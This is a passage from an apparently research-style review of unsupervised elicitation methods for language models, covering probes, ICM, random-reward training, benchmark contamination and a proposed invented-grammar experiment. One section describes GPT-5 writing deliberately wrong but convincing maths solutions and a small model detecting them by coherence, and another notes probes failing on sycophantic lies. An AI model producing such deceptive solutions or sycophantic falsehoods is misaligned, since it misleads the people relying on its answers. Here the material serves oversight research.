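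Joshi and colleagues' evidence from a real model has similar limits. They fine-tuned the chat model Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its share of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on a fifth of the available questions produced most of this gain, which suggests that the model could already distinguish true answers from false ones. However, they point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a different set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

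Large models also seem to represent more than one thing that resembles truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found some directions that track truth across many subjects and others that track it in only one. Probes that transferred well between most subjects failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow what is true or what merely sounds true, by giving them obvious examples and then asking about surprising facts and common misconceptions. During pretraining, the models kept switching between following what is true and following what sounds true. The toy corpora cannot produce this confusion, because truth is the only property on which their statements agree. On the web, statements that appear together also share a topic, a style and a political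 outlook, and tracking any of these helps a model predict the next sentence.

To test the theory on natural text, researchers could pretrain one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus after swapping factual sentences between documents on the same subject and in a similar style. Every fact would appear just as often, but reliable and unreliable sources would no longer be separate. If a truth direction formed equally well in the second model, co-occurrence could not be the main reason for it.

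## Comparing strong base models with weaker, earlier and untrained ones

Applying the same elicitation method to several existing base models and comparing the results is much cheaper than pretraining a model on altered text. The models may differ in size, amount of training completed, developer or training data. The extreme case is an untrained network, whose weights are random and have not been shaped by human writing.

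A weaker model has usually learned less about everything. If a small model sorts mathematical solutions badly and a large one sorts them well, the small one may lack a concept of correctness or may be unable to follow the mathematics. Each model therefore needs its own golden-label ceiling, as in a corpus ablation. If the small model falls well short of its own ceiling, it can do the task once it has seen the answers but lacks something the search requires.

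Even such a shortfall may have little to do with human judgement in the corpus. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on essentially the same text, so if elicitation works better on the larger model, that model must have learned more from that text. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, share an architecture but differ in how much text they have been trained on. Models from different developers differ in the text itself, along with almost everything else.

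### Larger and smaller models

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on TruthfulQA with both Llama models. It fell moderately short of golden labels with the smaller model and roughly matched them with the larger one. They conclude that ICM improves with the ability of the base model. But the smaller model came within about a point of its golden-label ceiling on GSM8K, so size matters more for some tasks than for others. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also leaked information from the golden labels. Such a rule helps a model that is already mostly right more than one that is close to guessing, so it may account for some of the difference between the two models.

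They also compared two of Anthropic's models on RewardBench, a public test of how well reward models pick the better of two answers. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of reward models trained on ICM's labels.

| Training pairs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 63 | 74 |
| 5,000 | 69 | 79 |

The stronger model added 10 or 11 points to the scores with ICM labels, about twice as much as a tenfold increase in data. The score with 512 human labels rose even more, by about 15 to 19 points. This range is inferred from the lead of 5,000 ICM labels over the human labels, which was 15.2% with Haiku and only 6% with Sonnet. If these are percentage points, the human labels gave about 54% with Haiku and 73% with Sonnet. If they are relative differences, the figures are about 60% and 75%. If better pretraining mainly made human labels unnecessary, one would expect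 the scores with ICM labels to rise more. The result does fit the idea that a strong model needs only a few labels to identify the task.

In one comparison, the smaller model's lower ability cannot by itself explain its worse result. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 67% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter one. CCS reached 75% on the smaller model when trained on a balanced set of commands, so that model's activations contained more information than the number probe could use. Perhaps the larger model represents truth about numbers and facts about commands in more similar ways, which would make labels from one subject more useful for the other.

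Very small models can do surprisingly well. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to hard applied mathematics problems, and also solutions that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters then scored them. Taken one at a time, the deceptive solutions got higher probabilities. The researchers next took groups of about five solutions on related topics and computed how much more probable they were together than separately:

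$$\text{PMI} = \log_2 P(a_1,\dots,a_k) - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\log_2 P(a_i)$$

This score, the pointwise mutual information, was higher for the honest solutions, even though the judge was surely too weak to check the mathematics. Qiu and colleagues argue that a liar has to avoid true statements that would expose the lie, so the lies are less consistent with each other. A simpler explanation is that honest solutions use the same standard methods and phrases. Repeating the test with a program that only counts which words occur together would show how much of the difference depends on wording.

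In another of their experiments, a search for coherent answers raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama on held-out GSM8K questions from roughly 30% to 40%. This was an instruction-tuned model, not a base model. Meta reports 44.4% for it with ordinary prompting, so the search may only have made up for a poor prompt.

Qiu and colleagues also asked which kind of training gives the best prior. They used base, chat and reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models to measure the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. They then checked how well coherence tracked those eight models' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Small versions of all three did about equally well. As size increased, the base models improved most, followed by the reasoning models and then the chat models. The researchers suggest that training on human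 preferences makes coherence track accuracy less closely, which would be a reason to use base models for elicitation. But a correlation over eight models is very imprecise. A measured value of 0.5, for example, would have a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.9. The ratings also reflect people's preferences, and people can prefer false answers.

### Moral judgements in four base models

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the two Llamas, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B, which come from three developers. Besides Norm Bank, they used ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several kinds of moral judgement, with about 1,000 items of each kind. On everyday morality, Llama 8B and Mistral 7B scored 65% and 67% when asked directly, and ICM raised them to 86% and 96%. The two models are similar in size and starting accuracy, and the 10-point gap after ICM is far outside the margin of error, so something in how the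 two companies trained them must account for it. The corpus is an obvious candidate.

OLMo 2 did about as well as the much larger Llama 70B. Its training data is public, so researchers could count the moral verdicts in it and retrain a smaller version of the model without them. Outsiders cannot do either with Llama or Mistral.

The gains also differed by type of question. On items about duty and fairness, Llama 8B rose from about 58% to 80%. On utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60%, Mistral from 49% to 60%, and Llama 70B from 76% to 82%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller utilitarian gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possibility is that people often write moral judgments of everyday conduct but seldom compare how pleasant two experiences are. That would fit the claim that pretraining supplies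 the supervision, but difficulty alone could also explain the results, and only a golden-label ceiling for each model and task could distinguish these explanations. The comparison with human labels doesn't quite provide one, because the researchers describe it as fine-tuning chat models, while ICM ran on base models.

Their test of social bias has a more basic flaw. It consists of 8,094 statements that members of some group have, or should have, a certain human right. A model makes an error when it fails to affirm one. ICM reduced errors from 12.0% to 4.1%, but a search that collapsed and labelled every statement true would make no errors and need no moral knowledge.

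### Pretraining leakage

In all of these comparisons, the models had probably read something close to the test. Collin Burns and colleagues called this problem pretraining leakage in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They thought their models had seen many of the tasks at least indirectly, for instance as questions on internet forums or in a slightly different form. A future model may instead develop superhuman abilities without ever reading a human demonstration of them. Such latent abilities could be harder to elicit, which would make results on today's benchmarks too optimistic. The researchers also conjectured that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, it should help ICM and bootstrapping in particular, since both produce their labels by prompting.

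A vision experiment tested whether elicitation can work without leakage. It used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures, then trained a simple classifier on those labels using features from each of two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The classifier reached 60.7% with the weaker DINO model and 64.2% with the stronger one, compared with 63.7% and 74.9% when trained on correct labels. The PGR was therefore 0.58 for the weaker model and 0.42 for the stronger one. The stronger model was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap because its accuracy with correct labels was so much higher.

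The DINO models cannot have seen any written verdicts in pretraining, which makes this one of the cleaner results on the subject. The experiment is still not unsupervised elicitation, because AlexNet learned from human labels. Lao's objection also applies, because people had collected the pictures category by category for a classification benchmark. Pretraining therefore still depended on human choices about what to photograph and include, even though it did not use the category names.

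### Random rewards in different model families

Reinforcement learning can sharpen the comparison between model families. The model writes several answers to a question, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. If accuracy rises even though the rewards are random, the rewards cannot have contained information about which answers were right.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows how many percentage points it gained under each reward rule.

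| What the researchers rewarded | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped other model families. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the OLMo models gained substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. Smaller models were also less likely to benefit. The researchers then tested a label-free method that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to the test questions. Across ten models, it consistently helped Qwen models and, with few exceptions, did not help the others.

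Much of the gain seems to come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code to work out a problem, although it had no way to run the code and had to make up the output. It did this in 65% of its answers, and was right in 61% of these and 28% of the others. After training on random rewards, it wrote code in up to 96% of its answers. Simply making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, a gain of 15 points, compared with 21.4 from training on random rewards. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right more often when it didn't.

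So random rewards can help if the method a model uses most often also happens to be a good one. The model doesn't need to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones, as it does in ICM, where the output is a set of labels. Pretraining presumably supplied the tendency to reason in code, but that tendency isn't supervision in the sense of labelling answers.

It is less clear how random rewards strengthen a habit at all. In the usual algorithm, the $G$ answers to one question get rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its advantage:

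$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantages of a group add up to zero. If most of the rewarded answers are right, so are most of the penalised ones, and the updates should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far a single update can move a probability. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, while a word at 0.05 can only rise to 0.06. Clipping therefore allows larger increases for words that the model already favours. When the researchers switched clipping off, accuracy went up in some runs and down in others, apparently by chance.

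Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to guide learning, though clipping does make the model's answers more uniform. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They explain that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so fewer of them get rewarded by chance. This seems to better explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm than why they help. Chen and colleagues also cite other researchers who found no consistent gains and sometimes losses.

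Some of the gain may not be real. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute it mostly to Qwen having memorised test questions, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training activates stored answers. Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, so much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy they had without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several reinforcement learning papers report starting accuracies that are too low. The stray space in ICM's prompts caused the same problem by making the baseline look lower than it was. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real gains in capability.

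*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, leaves the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The contrast between model families is still good evidence that the effects of later training depend heavily on pretraining. It doesn't identify which pretraining text is responsible, since Qwen, Llama and OLMo differ in far more than the amount of Python in their pretraining data.

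### Checkpoints from a single training run

Comparing checkpoints avoids most of these differences. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems, using either correct or random rewards. They prove that random rewards carry no information about correctness, because training on them would have gone exactly the same way with a different answer key.

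After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than half a point on average. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model still solved only 2.5% of the problems, but correct rewards now added 79.5 points. Random rewards, which need no labels, added only 4.3 points, a PGR of about 5% with correct rewards as the ceiling. The model could learn the task, but it improved very little without rewards based on the right answers.

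This changed soon after the start of midtraining, when the developers switched from mostly web pages to a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. After 5 billion tokens of it, equal to about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, the model scored 13.5% before training with random rewards, which added 26.8 points on average. Of the comparisons between existing models, this one comes closest to showing that particular text supplies what a label-free method needs.

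The effect was erratic, however. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint ended between 59% and 77.5%. Given the average across all eight, the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The average gain exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve midtraining checkpoints tested, and at another, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. Later checkpoints did not reliably do better than earlier ones, as they should have if the curated text had been steadily adding supervision.

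The timing also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards brought the model to 97.5% on questions that required looking up invented facts in the prompt, but only to 8.5% on arithmetic. In programming, correct and random rewards both began to help during midtraining. SmolLM2, a smaller model, gained from correct rewards but never much from random ones.

A model's direct accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much it will improve. Two of the OLMo checkpoints scored 3.5% on arithmetic before training, but with correct rewards one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%. Matching models only on their starting accuracy would hide this difference.

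Mao and colleagues also tested Chen and colleagues' idea that stronger models benefit because they produce better answers. They collected answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first midtraining checkpoint, assigned the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set of answers, 16 times per combination.

| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint that trained on them | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Accuracy in the best run |
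|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Midtraining | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Midtraining | Midtraining | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so the quality of the answers cannot be the whole explanation. The more striking last column is a misleading measure of what a model does without labels. Unlike the averages, it requires someone to use the correct answers to find the best of 16 runs, and this choice can add up to 4 bits of supervision.

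The researchers also replaced every question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. The training data contained no mathematics in either case, so the runs with the instruction can hardly have learned any. More likely, the instruction made the model write in the style of a worked solution, and some runs happened to strengthen a style that helps. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be this superficial. The result is relevant to the question about pretraining because so much depended on a few words whose meaning the model had learned from text.

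These checkpoints are public, so the obvious next step is to run bootstrapping or ICM on each of them, and also to train each on golden labels. If the PGR on judging solutions jumps at the same checkpoint as the response to random rewards, researchers could first search the curated text for worked examples and marked answers. They could then repeat the short midtraining stage without them, which would take far less compute than a full ablation.

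### Networks with random weights

Only an untrained network is certain to contain no human judgement. But it cannot learn from examples in a prompt, so ICM would score 50% on it whether or not the method relies on human judgement learned in pretraining.

Training the same network on golden labels is more informative. From random weights, it could not learn English or arithmetic from only 2,560 labelled GSM8K solutions, but it could pick up simple cues, such as the length of a solution. If it reached 58% accuracy, a pretrained model that scored 58% after a label-free search might have relied on the same cues, and only accuracy above 58% would be good evidence of what pretraining contributed.

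A related problem with probing is that a successful probe may have learned the task from its labels rather than revealed what the network represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang raised this problem in 2019, and Mao and colleagues take it up again. Hewitt and Liang addressed it with a control task, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have represented labels that were invented afterwards, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them during its own training. They defined selectivity as the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task. For GSM8K, one could assign an arbitrary label to each first name in the problems and check whether a probe learns that "Arnel" means true as easily as it learns which solutions are correct.

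Such controls matter because a linear probe on $d$ numbers can separate any labelling of up to $d+1$ points, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. Llama 8B's activations consist of 4,096 numbers, and Wen and colleagues' training set for GSM8K had 2,560 items. A supervised probe could therefore fit the golden labels or random labels perfectly, even if the network had no pretraining, so only accuracy on new items is informative.

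Canavan and colleagues instead used a probe with a random direction as their baseline. This keeps the trained network but removes the probe's training, whereas a control with random weights removes the network's training and keeps the probe's. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction overlaps with any given one by only about 1/64. Suppose that true and false statements differ by 4 standard deviations along one direction and not at all along the others, with equal noise in all of them. The right probe would rank a true statement above a false one more than 99% of the time, and a random probe would do so about 52% of the time. If a random probe does much better than this, the difference between true and false must dominate the activations, and most of the credit for finding it belongs to the pretrained network and the way the researchers paired the statements, rather than to the unsupervised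 method.

Choosing the best of many probes can also make chance accuracy look like a real result. Wen and colleagues reported 67% for CCS on GSM8K, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on Alpaca, after taking the best layer and the better of the two readings. If ten layers guessed independently on the 933 Alpaca test items, the best layer and reading would score about 53% on average, so an untrained network could have produced that figure. An untrained network is very unlikely to have produced the other two by chance alone, though it might have come closer by picking up superficial cues.

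The best-known finding that also holds in untrained networks concerns sparse autoencoders, which Rathi and Radford used to find medical tokens. Researchers often have a language model describe each feature that an autoencoder finds, then score how well the description predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that networks with random weights get similar scores to trained ones. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, so a feature can still respond to a particular word, and "active on the word *harmless*" is an easy description to confirm. A feature that seems to represent "true" or "harmless" is therefore weak evidence that a network has the concept. A feature that separates true from false statements made of the same words would be much better evidence.

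Elicitation from prompts should not work on an untrained network. Random rewards should not produce gains either, since those gains were already absent after 34 billion tokens of training. An untrained network can still fit its training labels perfectly, and choosing the best probe still gives small advantages. A search that fine-tunes the network as it goes may also work wherever correct answers differ from incorrect ones in length or punctuation. No published study appears to have run ICM or CCS on untrained networks with all of these controls.

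A better control would be a model that can learn from examples in a prompt but was never trained on human text. Such a model may be feasible, because some researchers train language models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, as in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Researchers could stop after the artificial stage, check that the model can learn a new rule from labelled examples, and then run ICM on items written in the artificial language. If the search found a sensible division of the items, it would show that coherence can select a rule without human text. The people who designed the sequences would still have determined which rules the model favours, so they would have to generate the sequences without the target rule in mind.

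## Tasks with no precedent in text

Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and test it on a task that has no precedent in text. This is difficult because the task must exclude written judgments about the distinction while leaving some other information that could lead to the answer.

### A preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built one such task to show where ICM fails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers used prompts and a filter to ensure that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. The golden labels always marked that poem as better. The researchers prompted the 70-billion-parameter Llama only to choose the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing.

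The model could tell which poem in each pair contained the word "sun", and a labelling that always preferred that poem would be easy to predict from a few examples. But nothing in the poems or the prompt indicates that the sun is good. If a second researcher who dislikes the sun uses the same poems and prompt, all the golden labels flip, but the method receives identical inputs and has no reason to behave differently. A method whose labels agree with the first researcher 70% of the time would therefore agree with the second 30% of the time. For any method, the average over the two preferences is 50%.

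A method could still succeed on one of these tasks by chance. If the search had used the sun to sort the poems, it would have scored close to 100% or close to 0%, depending on which group it labeled better. A score near 50% suggests that it sorted them by something else. Wen and colleagues' explanation is that the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun.

The failure shows that a method needs some specification of what to look for. It doesn't show that pretraining supplied that specification wherever ICM succeeds, because this task lacks every other possible source too. A method that relied only on regularities in the examples, and not on human judgement, would also fail on these poems.

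### Preferences, hidden structure and new combinations

An arbitrary preference is an extreme case, and other tasks without precedent in text give a method more information. Some require a new concept that the structure of the unlabelled examples reveals. For example, suppose 2,000 diary entries by two people who have never published anything were shuffled together. There would be no record of who wrote which entry, but a careful reader could sort most of them into two piles by the writers' habits of spelling and phrasing.

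Other tasks ask for a new combination of familiar concepts, which the prompt has to describe. For example, a prompt could ask for statements that are either true or about an animal, but not both. Many texts discuss truth or animals, but presumably none discuss this category. If half of the statements are true, half are about animals and the two properties are unrelated, labelling by truth alone scores 50%. If the prompt instead asked for statements that are both true and about an animal, labelling by truth alone would score 75%, so a fairly high score would be weak evidence that the model had combined the two concepts.

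In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used fictional languages to show that models can follow descriptions of unfamiliar combinations. They described each language without giving example sentences. They chose features that are rare or absent in ordinary text, so that imitating familiar writing would often produce the wrong output. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most models followed most of the rules. The output of a base version of Llama also shifted toward the rules, but less.

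A model can therefore apply a category that nobody labelled in the corpus. The claim that pretraining supplies the supervision must then be about the parts of the category and the words for them. But the descriptions in these experiments specified the task exactly. A concept that can be inferred only from the structure of the examples is a harder test, because neither the prompt nor the corpus specifies how to divide them.

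### A worked example with an invented grammar

Sixteen made-up syllables can be arranged in eight pairs, each with an opener and a closer, such as *ba* with *pe*, *ko* with *lu*, *ti* with *sa* and *mu* with *ni*. A grammatical string consists of several different openers followed by their closers in reverse order, as in *ba ko ti mu ni sa lu pe*. Any other order of the closers makes the string ungrammatical, as in *ba ko ti mu sa pe ni lu*. These two strings have the same length and the same syllables.

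The training set contains 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical strings. In each group, half of the strings are eight syllables long and half are ten, and half of each group contains *ba*. Length and the presence of *ba* are included as rival ways to sort the strings, and sorting by either one scores 50% on grammar.

A short calculation confirms that the unlabelled strings reveal the grammar. Four closers can come in 24 orders, so someone who doesn't know the rule needs $\log_2 24 = 4.58$ bits to record the order in an eight-syllable string. Someone who knows it needs one bit to record whether the string is grammatical, and $\log_2 23 = 4.52$ more bits if it isn't:

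$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 23 = 3.26 \text{ bits on average}$$

The rule saves about 1.3 bits per string, or 1,300 bits for the thousand shorter strings, which is far more than it takes to state the rule. The structure also shows which group is which, since only the grammatical strings share an order.

ICM's score does not include this saving, because mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts the labels from the strings, not how well it predicts the strings. The rule "true if the string is long" makes the labels at least as predictable as the grammar does, so ICM will find the grammar only if the base model uses the order of the syllables more readily than their number. A different unsupervised method could use the saving directly by fine-tuning the model on all the unlabelled strings and then labelling as true those whose closers the model predicts best. An ideal learner would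 give the grammatical order a probability of 1/2 and each of the 23 other orders 1/46.

Given enough generated strings, this second method could work even on a network with random weights. If the untrained network found the grammar as well as the pretrained one did, pretraining would not be necessary for the task.

The prompt should mention only "the rule", without describing it. Requiring half of all labels to be true would prevent the degenerate labelling. A consistency rule that paired each grammatical string with an ungrammatical one made of the same syllables, and required different labels, would reveal much more. The strings in such a pair differ only in their order, so the pairing would rule out length and *ba* and practically reveal the answer.

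The table shows how to read some possible results, with invented figures in per cent.

| Ceiling | Agreement with grammar | Agreement with length | Agreement with *ba* | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92 | 51 | 50 | The search found the grammar |
| 95 | 8 | 49 | 50 | It found the grammar but reversed the labels |
| 95 | 50 | 98 | 51 | The model can learn the grammar but sorts by length |
| 95 | 51 | 50 | 52 | The search got stuck or followed an unknown rival |
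| 54 | 50 | 97 | 50 | The model can barely learn the grammar, so its failure to find it means little |

The first row would show that coherence can pick out a distinction that no person has ever judged. The corpus might still matter, because brackets in mathematics and computer code nest in the same way as these syllables. A second grammar could test this by using a scrambled order, such as the closers of the third, first, fourth and second openers. This grammar also allows only one of the 24 possible orders, so it saves just as many bits. If the model learned both grammars equally well from golden labels but the search found only the nested one, the preference for nesting would probably have come from the corpus.

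Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest is *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, in which Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught invented grammars to 18 base models. They trained the models only on grammatical strings, which amounts to labelling those strings as grammatical. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings with one random edit, which a parser had confirmed were ungrammatical. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model ranked a grammatical string above an edited one more than 99% of the time. A high ceiling is therefore realistic, at least for grammars like theirs.

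Results varied far more when the examples appeared only in a prompt. With up to 32 examples, the average for a model family ranged from 59% to 78%. Llama 3.1 8B, on which ICM nearly matched golden labels for GSM8K, was in the worst group, below 60%. ICM might fail on this model only because the model learns invented patterns poorly from a prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B were among the best and would be safer choices.

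The choice of symbols is a compromise between novelty and ease of use. Ghosh and colleagues got their worst prompting results with strings of tokens that the model had hardly seen in pretraining. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, a 2026 study of GPT-2, added new tokens to the model's vocabulary and confirmed that, before training, the model had no bias towards treating the new contexts differently. Added tokens are certain to be new, but a model has to be trained on them before it can use them, so they suit methods that fine-tune. Made-up syllables spelled with ordinary letters are more practical for a search that works through prompts.

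### How recent studies check that a rule is new

Several benchmarks from 2026 use invented rules, and their designers check novelty in different ways. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote or adapted 500 long documents, such as the laws of a fictional country, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The best model solved 23.7% of the tasks with the documents, while the model that the researchers tested without them solved less than 1%. That model therefore had not memorized the answers, but it may well have learned the concepts already, since judging a case in a fictional country still uses familiar ideas such as precedent.

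The same check is easy to run on the invented grammar. If a model labels more than half of the strings correctly when each is the only string in the prompt, the syllables or the wording must contain a clue.

In *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a player draws a path through a grid and has to discover which paths the hidden rules allow. A program generates the rules and compares each new one with an archive of existing ones. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that a rule is new relative to the pretraining data. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 20 handmade text games whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. A rule like this provides some evidence that players aren't just drawing on pretraining text, because a player who relies on what people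 normally write about offices will do the wrong thing.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) replaced meaningful names in a text adventure with nonsense such as "krev_A" to separate the structure of a rule from associations learned in pretraining. The change made little difference. They also made sure the examples were enough to recover the intended rule, a requirement they call identifiability. The poems about the sun would not meet this requirement, but the invented grammar does if we assume that the rule is whatever shortens the description of the strings.

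None of these benchmarks tests unsupervised elicitation. The games return scores, the puzzles highlight the cells that break a rule, the adventure includes demonstrations of successful play, and *CL-bench* puts the rules or the data behind them in the prompt. They can still help estimate performance ceilings. On a scale that compares a player's efficiency with that of people, Opus 5 scored 59.9 on the first five levels of Ning and colleagues' puzzles, and 97.8 when it was told the rules. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved only from 8.0 to 10.1. The larger model's main difficulty was finding the rules, while the smaller one could hardly apply them even after being told. The scores without the rules would not have been enough to distinguish these two problems.

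### Rival features in ordinary text

Researchers know the rivals in the invented grammar because they put them there, but ordinary text also contains rivals. Canavan and colleagues added a stray opinion to GSM8K problems by stating in the prompt that a professor had given one of the two proposed answers. This reduced most methods' accuracy far more than adding punctuation or changing the tense did.

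The researchers attribute this difference to salience, but the professor's authority could also explain it. Professors are usually right about school arithmetic, and a model that has learned this from text may treat the professor's answer as evidence about which solution is correct. It would then still be judging correctness, but from unreliable evidence. Researchers could test this by replacing the professor with a coin toss that picks one of the answers, a cue that would be just as visible but carry no authority. If accuracy dropped by as much as before, salience would be the better explanation.

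Most methods sorted political statements by leaning, even when the prompt was about factual correctness. The statements came from LIAR, a collection from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. The two prompts were nearly identical, but one described the statement as "politically left-wing" and the other as "factually correct". Farquhar and colleagues' proofs imply that consistency could not have prevented the confusion. Only ensembles that combined probes based on many principal components avoided it. In a forum summary of the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues note that these ensembles did not solve the same problem on a set of news comments, where toxicity competed with sexual explicitness.

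Part of the result on LIAR may come from the task's difficulty for the model used, the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A reader can often infer a speaker's politics from the wording of a statement, but has to know the facts to judge whether it is correct. The result still usefully complements the one on poems, where failure was expected because the prompt didn't name the preference. The LIAR prompt named a concept that people write about constantly, yet most methods sorted the statements by a different one.

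### Guessing an author's gender

Wen and colleagues also ran ICM on a task where models are much better than people. They took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be by the man. As in Alpaca, the consistency rule required opposite answers when the posts swapped places. The golden labels were the bloggers' self-reported genders. Five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience judged 100 of the test pairs.

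| Labels or judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Golden labels | 80.5 |
| ICM labels | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o labels | 77.0 |
| Human annotators | 60 |

With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so ICM's lead is real. The annotators did even worse on 48 training pairs, scoring 53.8%, although their answers were perfectly consistent.

This is good evidence that unsupervised labels can be more accurate than those of the available human annotators. But much of the advantage may predate elicitation. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a floor of about 75% on this task, which would mean that the model is already more accurate than the annotators when simply asked.

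The model's advantage also depends on human writing. People reveal their gender in text, directly or through details such as "my husband", and a model can connect these remarks with the topics and phrasing around them. It has read far more such text than any annotator. Gender is also one of the most common categories in the language. The pretraining corpus therefore supplied both the concept and the cues, even though no writer had to explain how they are related. Some of the posts may also have been in that corpus, because the dataset is public and dates from 2006.

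Asking a model to sort diary entries by which of two unpublished writers wrote them would remove most of the help it gets from pretraining. The model would still know a lot about style, but only the entries would show how these two writers differ. The model could instead sort the entries by topic or date, so both writers should cover the same subjects over the same period.

### Contamination and newly generated problems

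The exact answers to a familiar benchmark may be in the pretraining corpus. Reformatting the questions, as Wen and colleagues did, offers little protection against this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists indirect ways benchmark items can reach a corpus, including paraphrases, translations, teaching materials and written solutions. Searching for exact matches misses many of these.

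Wen and colleagues' evidence that Llama's training corpus is clean is indirect, because it rests on the failure of random rewards to help the model, which can have other causes. Wu and colleagues tested this more directly by showing models the beginning of each problem and measuring the percentage of problems for which they reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
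|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| LiveMathBench | 60% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 80% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The two models did equally badly on a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5. Qwen has plainly memorised much of MATH-500, so Llama is a better choice for elicitation experiments.

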